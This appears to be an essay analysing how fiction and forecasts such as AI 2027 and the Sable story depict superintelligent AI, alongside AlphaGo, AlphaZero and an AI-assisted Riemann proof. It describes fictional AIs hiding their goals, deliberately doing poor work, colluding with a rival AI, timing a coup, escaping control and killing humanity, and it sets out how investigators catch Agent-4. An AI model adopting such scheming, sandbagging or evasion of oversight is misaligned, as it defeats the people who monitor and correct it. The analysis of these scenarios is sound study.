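A defender of almost any villain can say that an apparent blunder served some purpose the audience hasn't seen. David A. Wheeler offers an ingenious defense of this kind in *Why are Humans used as Batteries (a power source) in the Matrix?* (2017). In the third *Matrix* film, a program explains that the machines delete any program that has no purpose. Wheeler suggests that the same rule would have required them to kill all the people they had defeated, and that some machines would have objected, perhaps to the point of civil war. Using people as batteries gave every human a purpose, however little power it produced.

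This would make the plan sensible and explain why the machines bother with people when they have fusion. It also fits a remark by Agent Smith, one of the machines' programs, that the first simulated world was a paradise in which nobody suffered, so the machines were not simply being cruel. But nobody in the films applies the law to human beings, and Wheeler, who supplied most of the intelligence in this explanation, admits that the Wachowskis may not have had any of it in mind.

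A hidden purpose is a fair excuse for an apparent blunder if the story contains other evidence of that purpose, and if the purpose makes the strange move better than the obvious one. The *Sleeper Service* in *Excession* meets both conditions, because its secret fleet is real and its silly hobby is a good way to hide it.

Long before the city falls, Ultron makes a speech about Noah and the dinosaurs and says, "When the earth starts to settle, God throws a stone at it." He may want humanity's end to look like an act of God, so a quieter method would not satisfy him. That fits the vanity he shows throughout the film, and viewers can reasonably accept it as his motive for choosing to drop a city. It doesn't explain why he let a mind-reader stand next to him while he was planning it.

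*Ex Machina* (2014) uses a hidden purpose much better. In Horgan's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, an interview for *Scientific American*, Yudkowsky calls AI in film "universally awful" and names *Ex Machina* as the nearest thing to an exception. Its android, Ava, is locked in her maker's house. She seems to fall in love with Caleb, a young programmer who has come to test her, which at first looks like another unexplained human emotion. But well before the end, her maker warns Caleb that she might be pretending. Caleb helps her escape, and she leaves him locked inside.

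## AI 2027 and the Sable story: forecasts that need a superintelligent character

In 2025, two groups of writers created superintelligent characters because they thought companies might soon build a real superintelligence, and they wanted to show readers how that could go. Each group wrote a scenario, a detailed story about the future offered as a forecast or to illustrate an argument.

*AI 2027* (April 2025) is a forecast. Its main authors are Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their text to make it more engaging, and they credit him with "the fun parts". The middle part of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025) tells the story of an AI called Sable. The story is an illustration, and Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect events to follow it.

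Unlike a novelist, a forecaster can't decide both what the superintelligence does and how others respond, or declare that a doubtful plan works, because the superintelligence has to deal with governments, rival companies and laws of nature as they really are.

### An "impossible task"

Kokotajlo had written an earlier scenario in August 2021. In it, he anticipated the rise of chatbots, sweeping controls on exports of AI chips, training runs costing $100 million, and models that reason step by step in writing. In the post announcing *AI 2027*, he says he had meant to continue that story past human-level AI but "chickened out" and stopped at 2026.

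The new scenario runs past 2030. The authors wrote it one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending. Then they discarded the whole draft and repeated the process. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out a crisis around a table, and on comments from more than 100 people, including dozens of experts.

Doyle started from Watson's war service and worked backwards to his tan. Kokotajlo and his colleagues worked forwards without aiming at a particular ending, so at least on the first pass they could not plant details to suit a later triumph. The exercises also gave them opponents, which novelists lack. If somebody else is playing China, the author can't decide that China will do nothing. However, anyone who plays a superintelligence is still human, so the exercises can suggest how people would respond to it but not what it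 would think of.

AI 2027 calls the task of predicting how superhuman AI would go "impossible". It compares this to predicting how a third world war in 2027 would go, except that superhuman AI is even less like anything that has happened before. It argues that the attempt is still worthwhile, just as it is worthwhile for the US military to play out a war over Taiwan.

They also say where they become less confident. Through 2026, they mostly extend existing trends in computing power and test scores. In 2027 the AIs start speeding up AI research, and the authors think the pace could be up to five times faster or slower than they describe. By October 2027 they are guessing at the strategy of systems more capable than the best humans in most domains, which they liken to predicting "the chess moves of a player who is much better than us."

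They could have stopped there and written that the AI would find some way to win. They decided this would lose much of the project's value, so they described specific moves, knowing the real ones would be different.

### Copies, results and reasoning

In *AI 2027*, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses each of its AIs to help build the next, in a race with a Chinese company called DeepCent. By September 2027 its best system, Agent-4, has goals of its own and is hiding them. Researchers find worrying evidence, and a committee votes on whether to keep using Agent-4.

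In the "race" ending, the committee votes six to four to carry on. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, which serves Agent-4 instead of the company and gradually wins the government's trust. Agent-5 makes a secret bargain with the Chinese AI, and in 2030 their joint successor kills nearly everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes six to four against carrying on. The company shuts Agent-4 down and builds a more trustworthy series, from Safer-1 to Safer-4. People survive and grow rich, but a small committee controls the AIs.

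The authors convey the superhuman systems partly through numbers, partly by stating what they achieve, and occasionally by showing how they reason.

| System | Numbers and speed | Stated ability | Reasoning shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-3 | 200,000 copies at 30 times human speed | Writes code better than any human | Very little |
| Agent-4 | 300,000 copies at 50 times human speed, later 60 | Better at AI research than any human | What goal to give its successor |
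| Agent-5 | 400,000 copies at 100 times human speed, later 200 | Far beyond human geniuses in every field | Why it should wait before seizing power |
| Safer-3 | Hundreds of thousands of copies | Better than top experts at nearly everything | Three ways to deal with China |
| Safer-4 | Almost 500,000 copies at 40 times human speed | Vastly smarter than top humans in every domain | How to divide the future with a rival AI |

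The numbers are the most solid part of *AI 2027*. In the notes, Kokotajlo and Lifland explain that OpenBrain could run 200,000 copies of Agent-3 on 6 per cent of its computing power, given the size they expect the model to be. About four copies work together as one superhuman coder, so the workforce is equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coders, each sped up 30 times, or 1.5 million working at normal speed. Yet OpenBrain's methods improve only four times as fast as before, because extra coders bring diminishing returns and other parts of the research slow progress.

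All of this is weak superhumanity, and *AI 2027* handles it more carefully than most novelists do. A reader who disagrees with one of its speeds can look up the assumption behind it, whereas Vinge never explains why the Blight in *A Fire Upon the Deep* isn't ten times faster or slower.

The stated abilities are much less informative. *AI 2027* says that by mid-2028 anyone who talks to Agent-5 quickly realises that it is "on a completely different level" and gives extremely compelling advice, but the scenario includes none of that advice. In the other ending, Safer-4 is much better than Einstein at physics, but the scenario doesn't show any of its physics. When Agent-4 finally understands its own mind, "entirely new vistas open up before it", but none of them is described. Chiang treats Leon's view of the structure of knowledge the same way in "Understand".

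A few results come with evidence that readers can check. For example, the AIs design robots that build factories that build more robots, and the authors must estimate how quickly this economy could grow. They estimate that a car factory in Shanghai makes about 1.5 million tons of cars a year and weighs well under a million tons, so it produces its own weight in less than a year. Some plants and insects double in weeks. In the story, economic growth speeds up by about 1.5 orders of magnitude, which would cut the economy's doubling time from 20 years to about seven and a half months (20 / 10<sup>1.5</sup> years). The car factory comparison is generous, because a car factory does not make car factories, but readers can argue about it without knowing how the robots work.

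### Good advice from a machine

The reasoning shown in *AI 2027* is at a human level. When the President asks Safer-3 for advice about China, it gives three options: hold back and let China overtake, race to win, or make a deal. The President chooses to race. Any competent adviser could have produced that list in a morning, so the answer doesn't show why OpenBrain's chief executive now runs most of his decisions past Safer-3.

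Agent-4's plan for studying its own mind is better. It starts with tiny networks, works out simpler methods that do the same job, finds which of its techniques still work on larger networks, and finally applies them to itself. This is a sensible outline for a research programme, and a human specialist could have written it. AI 2027 necessarily leaves out the discoveries that would make each stage succeed.

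Agent-4 also has to decide what its successor should want. Its drives conflict, and it can't tell which are its real goals. It therefore puts off most of the question and gives Agent-5 a single aim, to make the world safe for Agent-4. Readers can see that this is a clever way to avoid solving a philosophical problem under time pressure.

The best reasoning in AI 2027 is about patience. In December 2027, Agent-5 could plausibly stage a coup, but people might still manage to switch it off. AI 2027 points out that by waiting a few years, Agent-5 would lose only a tiny fraction of what it could eventually gain from space, whereas with a failed coup it might lose everything. Suppose that waiting loses a millionth of the prize and that acting now adds a one per cent chance of losing it all. The expected loss from waiting is then 10,000 times smaller.

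The bargain in the slowdown ending also contains a real idea. The two AIs agree to design a third, Consensus-1, to enforce their treaty, and both countries gradually replace their chips with new ones that can run only Consensus-1. If one side cheats when the replacement is 30 per cent complete, it has to fight 30 per cent of its own machines as well as all of its opponent's. Readers can follow why this would discourage cheating, but AI 2027 merely asserts the superhuman part, that the AIs can build chips and an AI that nobody can tamper with. It also calls the public version of the treaty "a masterstroke" that gives both countries practically everything they want, but does not give its terms.

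All this falls well short of what the characters could do. The five writers and 100 commenters spent far less than a full working year of 2,000 hours each on the scenario. Even that much thinking would take 400,000 copies of Agent-5, running at 100 times human speed, only about 19 seconds. So even if each copy were no cleverer than Kokotajlo, the plan in the scenario would be no better than Agent-5's first rough draft.

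AI 2027 handles this problem well. It deliberately avoids giving Agent-5 the power to talk anybody into anything, because readers would doubt it. Agent-5 does ordinary office politics and lobbying among officials who already want to believe that it is safe. According to its authors, the story doesn't need superhuman persuasion and would make sense even if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as "a typical corporate lobbyist".

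That works for the politics but not for the engineering. A typical lobbyist could not redesign Agent-4's mind, and a typical engineer could not direct the building of a million robots a month. *AI 2027* again only states the events that most need a superior mind. Most of what readers can follow in it is therefore weak superhumanity. The strong kind appears in descriptions such as the claim that, in AI research, Agent-5 is twice as far beyond the best human genius as that genius is beyond a typical OpenBrain scientist.

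### How Agent-4 gets caught

The AI 2027 team found the slowdown ending harder to write because they were trying to reach a good outcome from a difficult position, which meant having people beat a mind better than their own.

OpenBrain first locks the shared memory that half a million copies of Agent-4 use to communicate, so they have to message one another in English. Investigators then isolate saved versions of Agent-4 from one week earlier, two weeks earlier and so on, and ask each the same questions about its research. The copies all claim that the work is too complicated for people to understand. When the investigators press for details, the copies tell contradictory lies.

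Locking the memory is a fair way to make Agent-4 lose, because it removes a resource without impairing its judgement. The contradictory lies are harder to accept, since even children know to agree on a story before they are questioned. Agent-4 does about a year of thinking every week, knows that other models are watching it, and is questioned about its own subject. By the standard that counted against Ultron, it should have had a cover story ready.

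AI 2027 has a partial excuse, since Agent-4 is only somewhat superhuman at this point. It also admits in a note that it is "very plausible" that the company would never catch such scheming. The hopeful ending therefore relies on a mistake that its authors would not count on in real life.

Agent-4 makes another mistake that is much easier to believe, because no reader would have known how to avoid it. It has deliberately done poor work on research that might expose it, and it expects the researchers to compare this with its work on harmless tasks. So it also does badly on a few of those, but it picks the wrong ones.

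### How the forecast has fared

The title "AI 2027" has misled some people about what the authors expected. When they published, they considered 2027 the single most likely year for AI to match humans in general. Their medians, the dates by which they thought it as likely as not that such AI would arrive, ranged from 2028 to 2035.

They have since revised their dates in both directions. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI that a leading company would keep over all its human software engineers if it had to choose. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead estimated in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI was progressing at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace. At 75 per cent, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60 per cent in early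 2028.

These forecasts assume that nobody slows the technology down on purpose. In a comment on the August update, a reader of the AI Futures Project's blog quotes November 2028 as Kokotajlo's median date for an AI at least as good as top experts at virtually every mental task. The same reader says Kokotajlo's most likely year has moved from 2027 to 2028.

The authors also graded their own story. They think the chapter for early 2026, "Coding Automation", was very accurate, and Alexander makes a similar claim in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The chapter for mid-2026, in which China merges its AI companies' efforts, was "more of a miss". Their biggest error was in predicting how important the public would say AI was in a particular survey.

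Agent-4 does not appear in the story until September 2027, so none of these grades concerns a superintelligent character. A good record on coding and computing power is a reason to trust the authors about the pace of AI progress, but it gives little evidence about whether a real Agent-5 would be patient, or whether a Chinese AI would confess its disloyalty to an American one.

The two endings have changed less than the dates. AI 2027 warned from the start that it recommended neither ending and that the slowdown ending made optimistic assumptions about alignment, the effort to give an AI the goals its makers intend. Luisa Rodriguez and Elizabeth Cox, introducing a 2026 interview with Kokotajlo, describe the endings as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power. That is gloomier than the scenario, which leaves open whether the committee in the slowdown ending eventually gives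 up control.

### Sable

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a fictional company called Galvanic trains an AI named Sable. Sable escapes the company's control, gathers resources in secret and then wipes out humanity.

Yudkowsky and Soares also begin with numbers. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a list of changes that the makers of a 40-minute video made to the story, with quotations from the book. Sable does not think in words. It thinks in vectors, lists of 16,384 numbers, and produces a hundred of them a second on each of 200,000 processors for sixteen hours. That makes

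100 × 200,000 × 57,600 ≈ 1.15 trillion vectors.

If each vector counted as one English word, a person thinking 200 words a minute for sixteen hours a day would need about 16,000 years to match the total. The book rounds it down to a trillion and gives 14,000 years.

Yudkowsky and Soares claim strong superhumanity for Sable, not just speed. They suggest that a vector may hold much more meaning than a word, and they compare the 200,000 processors to brains that share memories rather than to people talking to one another. As Sable keeps thinking, it develops what amounts to a new language, as different from its old one as scientific language is from folk theory. Yudkowsky and Soares support their claim with this analogy and do not give a sample of the language, which readers could not have understood.

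Galvanic gives Sable a set of math problems that includes the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody had proved when the book appeared. Sable solves some of the others but leaves that one alone because a proof would attract too much attention. The decision is sensible and easy to follow. It is also convenient for the authors, who could not have supplied a proof. Stapledon did something similar when he had Fido keep John's most successful inventions secret.

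The video's Sable is closer to today's systems. It thinks in text and runs as many separate copies instead of one unified mind. The video makers concluded that the story does not need major breakthroughs and that stronger versions of existing technology might be enough. This mildly supports the idea that the outcome doesn't depend on the details, but the support is weaker because they were adapting a story whose ending they already knew.

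### Hard calls and easy calls

Yudkowsky and Soares separate predictions into hard calls and easy calls. In *Why did you pick this setup?*, on the book's website, they say that predicting which breakthroughs will come in which order is a hard call, like predicting the exact weather a month from now. An easy call is possible when almost all the paths into the future end in the same place. For example, nobody can forecast the weather in Oslo for a particular day next January, but the month will almost certainly be colder than July.

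Yudkowsky and Soares think it is hard to predict the order of events leading to superintelligence, but easy to predict human extinction if anyone builds such a mind with present methods. This is Vingean uncertainty applied to history. The Sable story illustrates the prediction of extinction by following one path, which they describe as an arbitrary choice among many.

They set the story in the near future because that was easier to write, not because they are sure superintelligence is close. A later setting would have needed more invented technology and politics, and each invented detail could be wrong or distract the reader. They say the story could also have begun with AI progress stalling for years before somebody finds a better method, or with progress continuing smoothly as people patch each problem, until one ordinary day the AIs are able to take over.

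Yudkowsky and Soares also expect the real future to be much stranger than anything readers would accept. If someone went back to 1925 to explain social media or obesity, most of the people they spoke to would never have driven a car or seen a refrigerator. An accurate story about our time would have seemed confused and absurd to them. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore call their own story "more plausible, and thus less realistic."

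This admission is sensible, but if readers will accept only plans that make sense to them beforehand, the authors have to leave out anything like the air conditioner in the eleventh century. Sable on the page must therefore be less inventive than Sable is supposed to be. But a plausible story can also make its villain look more capable than it would be. A smooth account leaves out the delays, broken equipment and lucky discoveries that might ruin a real plan, and nobody played the part of Sable's opponents.

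The two scenarios also differ in how they can be shown to be wrong. *AI 2027* predicts that China will merge its AI companies' efforts in 2026. If that doesn't happen, the forecast is wrong on that point, and its authors lower the grade they give it. But if a reader finds a flaw in Sable's plan, Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that Sable would have done something else.

### Does an ending need a path?

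In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, the founders of the AI company Mechanize, complain that the book offers parables and a long piece of fiction instead of evidence. They ask for a theory that makes predictions about present systems and could turn out to be false, though they agree it would be unreasonable to ask for an existing murderous superintelligence. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* calls the argument urgent but "not well developed".

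Their objection leads to a narrower one, that if nobody can describe a credible way for an AI to defeat humanity, nobody has established that it would. Describing a path that its own authors call arbitrary doesn't establish it either.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that their case rests on the abstract arguments in the first part of the book. In *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, they consider what would happen if governments closed the routes that Sable uses. They expect a superintelligence to find another route, most likely one "that we can't anticipate today". A critic may well find this answer too easy, because it would work equally well against any proposed safeguard.

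A long story is unlikely to happen exactly as told, but its ending may still be likely. If Sable's path has 20 independent steps, each with an 80 per cent chance of working, the whole path has about a 1.2 per cent chance of working (0.8<sup>20</sup>). If a hundred different paths lead to the same ending, that ending could still be very likely. Yudkowsky and Soares write that ten stories, or a hundred, would have been more convincing than one.

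More stories support the forecast only if they differ in the steps that people doubt. If every story requires the AI to have goals that conflict with human survival, and the chance of that is 10 per cent, then the chance of the ending is at most 10 per cent, even if there are a thousand ways to carry it out. Yudkowsky and Soares say that optimistic stories usually make the AI unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically weak. The pessimistic stories all depend on alignment being hard and the AI being powerful, so the dispute should be about those assumptions and not about whether Sable could have got past a particular obstacle.

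### When chess helps

The reply about unforeseen routes works in chess. If a club player explains how he will stop Stockfish from attacking his king, we can still expect him to lose, even if we can't say how. But we have reasons for expecting this, and we lack some of them in the case of a superintelligence.

We know that Stockfish is trying to win, but people disagree about what a future AI will want. Yudkowsky and Soares point to models that have blackmailed people in tests or cheated on coding tasks. Barnett and colleagues answer that such behaviour is rare and recognisably human, so it is poor evidence of alien goals. Yudkowsky and Soares think the exact goal matters little, because for almost any goal, keeping people alive would not be the best way for a superintelligence to achieve it. If they are right, chess is a better guide than it seems, but the chess example can't establish their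 claim about goals, which is a separate part of the abstract argument.

We also know that Stockfish can win from the starting position in chess, but could not win with only a king. Nobody has a complete list of the rules for taking over the world. People often present this as an advantage for the AI, which may find moves we have never thought of, but it may also run into unexpected obstacles, such as experiments that take years however well they are designed. *AI 2027* includes a bottleneck of this kind, in which Agent-4's enormous workforce speeds up research only about 50 times because it has to wait for computing power.

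Finally, chess has records of millions of games, so a forecast that Stockfish will beat a club player extends a pattern seen in many results. We have no such record for superintelligence, because none has ever competed against humanity. If a team of security testers has broken into 95 of the last 100 banks it tried, a manager who hires the team should expect it to get into his bank too, even if he can't find the weak spot. He should not expect an equally brilliant inventor to build a perpetual-motion machine, because physics rules it out. Someone who knew nothing about burglary or physics couldn't tell from cleverness alone whether the testers or the inventor would succeed.

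The chess analogy therefore supports the claim that we shouldn't need to know the winning moves, but it can't show that such moves exist or that the AI would want to make them.

Critics who demand a path can reasonably ask for a plan that would work, but not for the superintelligence's actual plan, which by Vinge's Principle nobody can provide. A superintelligence could use any plan that a person can think of, so one credible human plan would set a minimum for what it could do. This is why the lobbyist in *AI 2027* is such a useful device. If the political takeover would succeed with a lobbyist's skills, it would succeed with better ones, and readers can judge whether a lobbyist's skills would be enough from what they know about politics.

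If many capable people tried to find such a plan and failed, that would be some evidence against the danger, but not very strong evidence, for the same reason that people in the eleventh century would have been poor judges of whether air conditioners were possible. A commenter on Barnett and colleagues' essay similarly argues that some dangers might appear only in systems much more capable than today's, so a lack of examples now would not rule them out.

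Barnett and colleagues also expect AIs to pass through many intermediate stages between helplessness and enormous power. They point out that Microsoft, for example, is hard to shut down but could not conquer the world. They argue that people could watch AIs at those stages, notice what goes wrong and correct it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to raising hostile dragons, which will roast their owners once fully grown, however slowly they grow. Barnett and colleagues reply that nobody knows anything about dragons.

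Chess programs improved slowly, over decades, in full view of the players. People learned a lot from watching them, and Magnus Carlsen knows how strong Stockfish is, but he still can't beat it. He can decline to play, or play only if it starts without a rook. Gradual progress toward superintelligence gives people time to arrange similar conditions, but it helps much less if they wait until they are already facing one.

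### Rivals and delays in 2026

Some of the scenarios that followed in 2026 changed the story to rely less on one brilliant AI. In the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), Steven Veld gives OpenBrain two strong competitors, each only a month behind, because several companies were close together in the real race at the time. Veld also changes the slowdown ending's account of how OpenBrain discovers and shuts down its disloyal AI.

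Rivals of similar ability help a writer, as Reynolds helped Chiang in "Understand", because an AI can lose to an equal without doing anything stupid. But Veld must then write several superhuman strategists, and a mistake about one also spoils the others' replies to it.

The AI Futures Project released its next big scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in July 2026. The project calls this one a recommendation, not a prediction. In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040. Larsen told Axios (*First look*, 2026) that the aim was to spread the development over perhaps a decade "as opposed to just a single year." The two countries agree to a slowdown that each can verify. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the countries use the time to work on alignment, spread the technology's power more widely and keep the process reversible.

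Delaying superintelligence makes the story much easier to write. For ten years, presidents, officials and companies make the most important decisions, and the authors can draw on what such people have done before. Vinge used delay to get a plot, and it was one of the tricks he described to Blaschke. Kokotajlo and his colleagues would also like real governments to delay superintelligence.

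## Machines that already outperform people: what superior thinking looks like from below

*AI 2027* and the Sable story are based on guesses about what a superhuman machine would do. In a few fields, machines already outperform the best people, and we have records of their moves and proofs, so we can compare some of the fiction with what these machines actually did.

### Move 37

In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games of Go in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. At move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, though a professional would have expected the third or fourth. The move completely surprised Lee and the commentators, and players still discuss it as an example of knowledge that only a machine had (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, 2023). AlphaGo won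 that game and took the match four games to one.

AlphaGo included a neural network trained on human games to predict what a person would play. The network put the chance of a person playing move 37 at about one in 10,000. AlphaGo played it anyway because its calculations favoured the move.

A move that unlikely can also be bad. In the fourth game, Lee played a brilliant and equally unexpected move, and AlphaGo misjudged the position and then made several odd moves. Commentators who had learned from move 37 to trust AlphaGo had reason to wonder whether these were brilliant too, but they were blunders, and Lee won. Anyone judging moves only by how strange they looked would have confused AlphaGo's best move with its worst, just as a chess player could confuse Deep Blue with RandomBlue.

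### What four grandmasters learned

Move 37 doesn't show whether people can learn to find such moves. Schut and colleagues tested this in chess with AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program that became superhuman by playing against itself, without learning from human games.

The researchers searched the activity inside AlphaZero's neural network for patterns that went with particular kinds of plan. They called these patterns concepts, and kept one only if it contained information found in AlphaZero's games but missing from human games, and if another program could learn it from examples. They then chose positions that illustrated each remaining concept well.

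Four grandmasters tried these positions as puzzles. One was rated between 2600 and 2700, and the other three between 2700 and 2800, close to the top of world chess. After a first attempt, they saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's calculated continuations, then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's choice.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Puzzles in each test |
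|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 16 |

Together, the grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. Chance alone would not often produce such a large gap, but the second set of puzzles may have been easier, and no comparison group practised without AlphaZero's solutions. The fourth grandmaster improved by one puzzle. But the scores may understate what the players learned, because in the final test they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another.

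In one of the first puzzles, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero instead sends the bishop further, lets a black pawn chase it away, and then retreats it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This seemingly pointless detour weakens the defences around Black's king by drawing the pawn forward, and in one continuation White can exploit the weakness by giving up the queen. After seeing the calculations, the grandmaster called the bishop move "clever as it provokes h6", meaning the pawn's advance. The grandmaster had solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the lesson, but solved two of the four new ones afterwards.

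Provoking a weakness in this way is an old idea, but Schut and colleagues think the queen sacrifice it sets up may be new. A novelist could explain the bishop's detour to readers who barely know the rules, even though one of the world's best players had missed it. A decision can therefore be very hard to find and still easy to appreciate.

The grandmasters learned from the machine, so they were more like Vinge's Mark Twain than his goldfish. But Schut and colleagues had removed any concept that another program could not learn, which probably also removed some that no person could learn. They also chose the pupils most likely to succeed. Even these pupils missed more than half of the final puzzles, and some lessons failed. In the first test, one grandmaster correctly pushed a pawn in a position where AlphaZero chose space over winning back a lost pawn. In the last test, the same grandmaster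 rejected a similar move.

Schut and colleagues suggest that people learn rules of thumb, such as getting the king to safety early, and find it hard to set them aside. AlphaZero never learned those rules. If they are right, some superhuman moves look strange because people have been taught to ignore them. A writer could then find a few good moves of this kind by asking which of a profession's rules are only habits.

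### Seventeen million lines

The grandmasters could study AlphaZero's moves at leisure before deciding whether they were good, whereas the judgement came first with the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the hypothesis. He had found the proof with the company's AI, Claude. It consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument, and he published no readable paper with it.

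The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and two programs confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code successfully, and several independently written checkers accepted the proof. The number theorist Michael Rubinstein ran his own checks at the University of Waterloo. One covered 1,484,729 definitions and intermediate results and found no errors, he reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

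Nobody had to understand the proof to do any of this. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). A mathematician reading 100 pages a day would need almost seven years to finish one. Torres also cites Konstantin Kakaes's prediction in Quanta Magazine that mathematicians would probably accept the proof before anyone understood it.

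On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted another proof of the same result, a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. The draft was unfinished, and Vakil had planned to wait another year before posting it. One expert had already spent months studying it. Within about eight hours of the posting, readers had used AI models to find problems in it, Vakil reported in an update. The proof Alpöge announced was correct, although nobody had read it.

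*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints much of Alpöge's own account. Alpöge says he guided the work towards a promising comparison with a simpler problem, but that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." His example, meant for other mathematicians, is the length of a chain of constructions used in the argument. For a sum over the numbers up to X, Claude suggested √X links, or a thousand when X is a million. Alpöge expects this to make his colleagues fall out of their chairs, then adds, "And yet, what else could it be?"

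He reacted to the suggestion much as the grandmaster reacted to the bishop move. He was surprised, then felt that it was obviously right. Writers of detective stories create the same effect by working backwards from the answer, but here nobody had the answer in advance.

In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) objects to giving Claude all the credit. He points out that Alpöge, an exceptionally talented mathematician, spent months guiding it, and he doubts that current AI could have done the job alone. His objection is fair. Alpöge reported on a better mind from outside, as Dr Watson does, but he also guided that mind, which Watson seldom did for Holmes.

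The proof also surprised forecasters. Just before the announcement, forecasters on Metaculus expected a proof around 2035, and in July they had expected one in the 2040s, although Mowshowitz warns that many don't keep their forecasts up to date. When asked about the chance of success within 40 days, Claude had answered 0.05 per cent. Spectators expect Stockfish to win because it has won so often, but before November nobody knew whether Claude could prove the Riemann hypothesis, so knowing Alpöge and Claude's goal gave no confidence about the result.

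### Checked first, understood later

In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) listed three AI-assisted results announced on 20 November in order of how "digested" they were. He put a readable proof about the equations of fluid flow first, then a second proof about fluids that was "technically human-readable" but still needed proper writing up, and the Riemann proof last.

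On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, also working with Claude, posted a shortened version of about 76,000 lines, less than half of one per cent of the original length. They also made a more readable edition of about 300,000 lines. The 76,000-line version passed Rubinstein's checks the next day.

Rubinstein has also been writing a guide for human readers, with the help of three AI systems, Claude, Codex and Gemini. His 265-page draft of 22 November reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen numbered statements but does not prove any of them outright. The human scientists in Chiang's "The Evolution of Human Science" struggle to interpret the metahumans' papers without this kind of assistant.

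A readable explanation can still mislead. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen on an earlier result about fluids, which OpenAI had announced with a written proof and a Lean proof. They found that the two proofs did not match, so the computer had checked a different argument from the one people read. A mathematician who follows every step of an explanation may still not know why the machine's proof works. Alpöge avoided this problem by publishing no written proof.

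Claude doesn't always present its mathematics in this form. It wrote up an earlier, partial result related to the Riemann hypothesis as a paper. According to Anthropic, Alpöge and his colleague Ralph Furman studied the paper to understand the result, while Claude and another staff member produced a Lean version. People could read that result and check it at the same time.

People can accept a proof before they understand it because mathematics has an unusually good way of checking answers. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky, who reacted to the news by saying that the same methods should "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test." Much of what fictional superintelligences do is harder to test. Agent-5 in *AI 2027* gives government officials extremely compelling advice that no program could check overnight. The officials would have to judge it by how persuasive it seemed or wait to see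 what happened.

The proof gives novelists new material. Yudkowsky and Soares had Sable leave the Riemann hypothesis alone, so they didn't have to supply a proof. Someone writing about Sable now could print a real proof as an appendix. It would be correct, but even the short version would fill 1,900 pages at 40 lines a page, and hardly any readers would get past the first page.

### Miscounting the coffee mugs

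Machines that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis also make mistakes a child could correct. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that most people find easy. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

The best five of 18 models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of the same question, they averaged 85.8 per cent. The same five scored 100 per cent when they had several tries, so they could answer every question, but not reliably. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with pictures than with text.

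The exam exaggerates how often models fail at easy tasks, because Kelly and colleagues built it from questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong and kept only those where a failure would look absurd. But the failures are real, and they weaken the visible-mistake test that Ultron failed, since a very capable machine can evidently make mistakes ordinary people would catch.

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that we shouldn't infer much from a single odd error. They point out that people fall for optical illusions, which might look ridiculous to a creature that didn't, but nobody takes this as evidence that people lack general intelligence. Similarly, an image-recognition program that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle may still be excellent at recognising most other things.

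Victor Stott, in Beresford's novel, looks more believable in this light. He absorbs an encyclopaedia in three weeks but can't manage the ordinary precautions that would keep him alive. The contradictory lies that copies of Agent-4 tell in *AI 2027* also seem less contrived. Today's models often answer the same question differently on different tries, so copies of a future one might too, though a system that had prepared for questioning should have done better.

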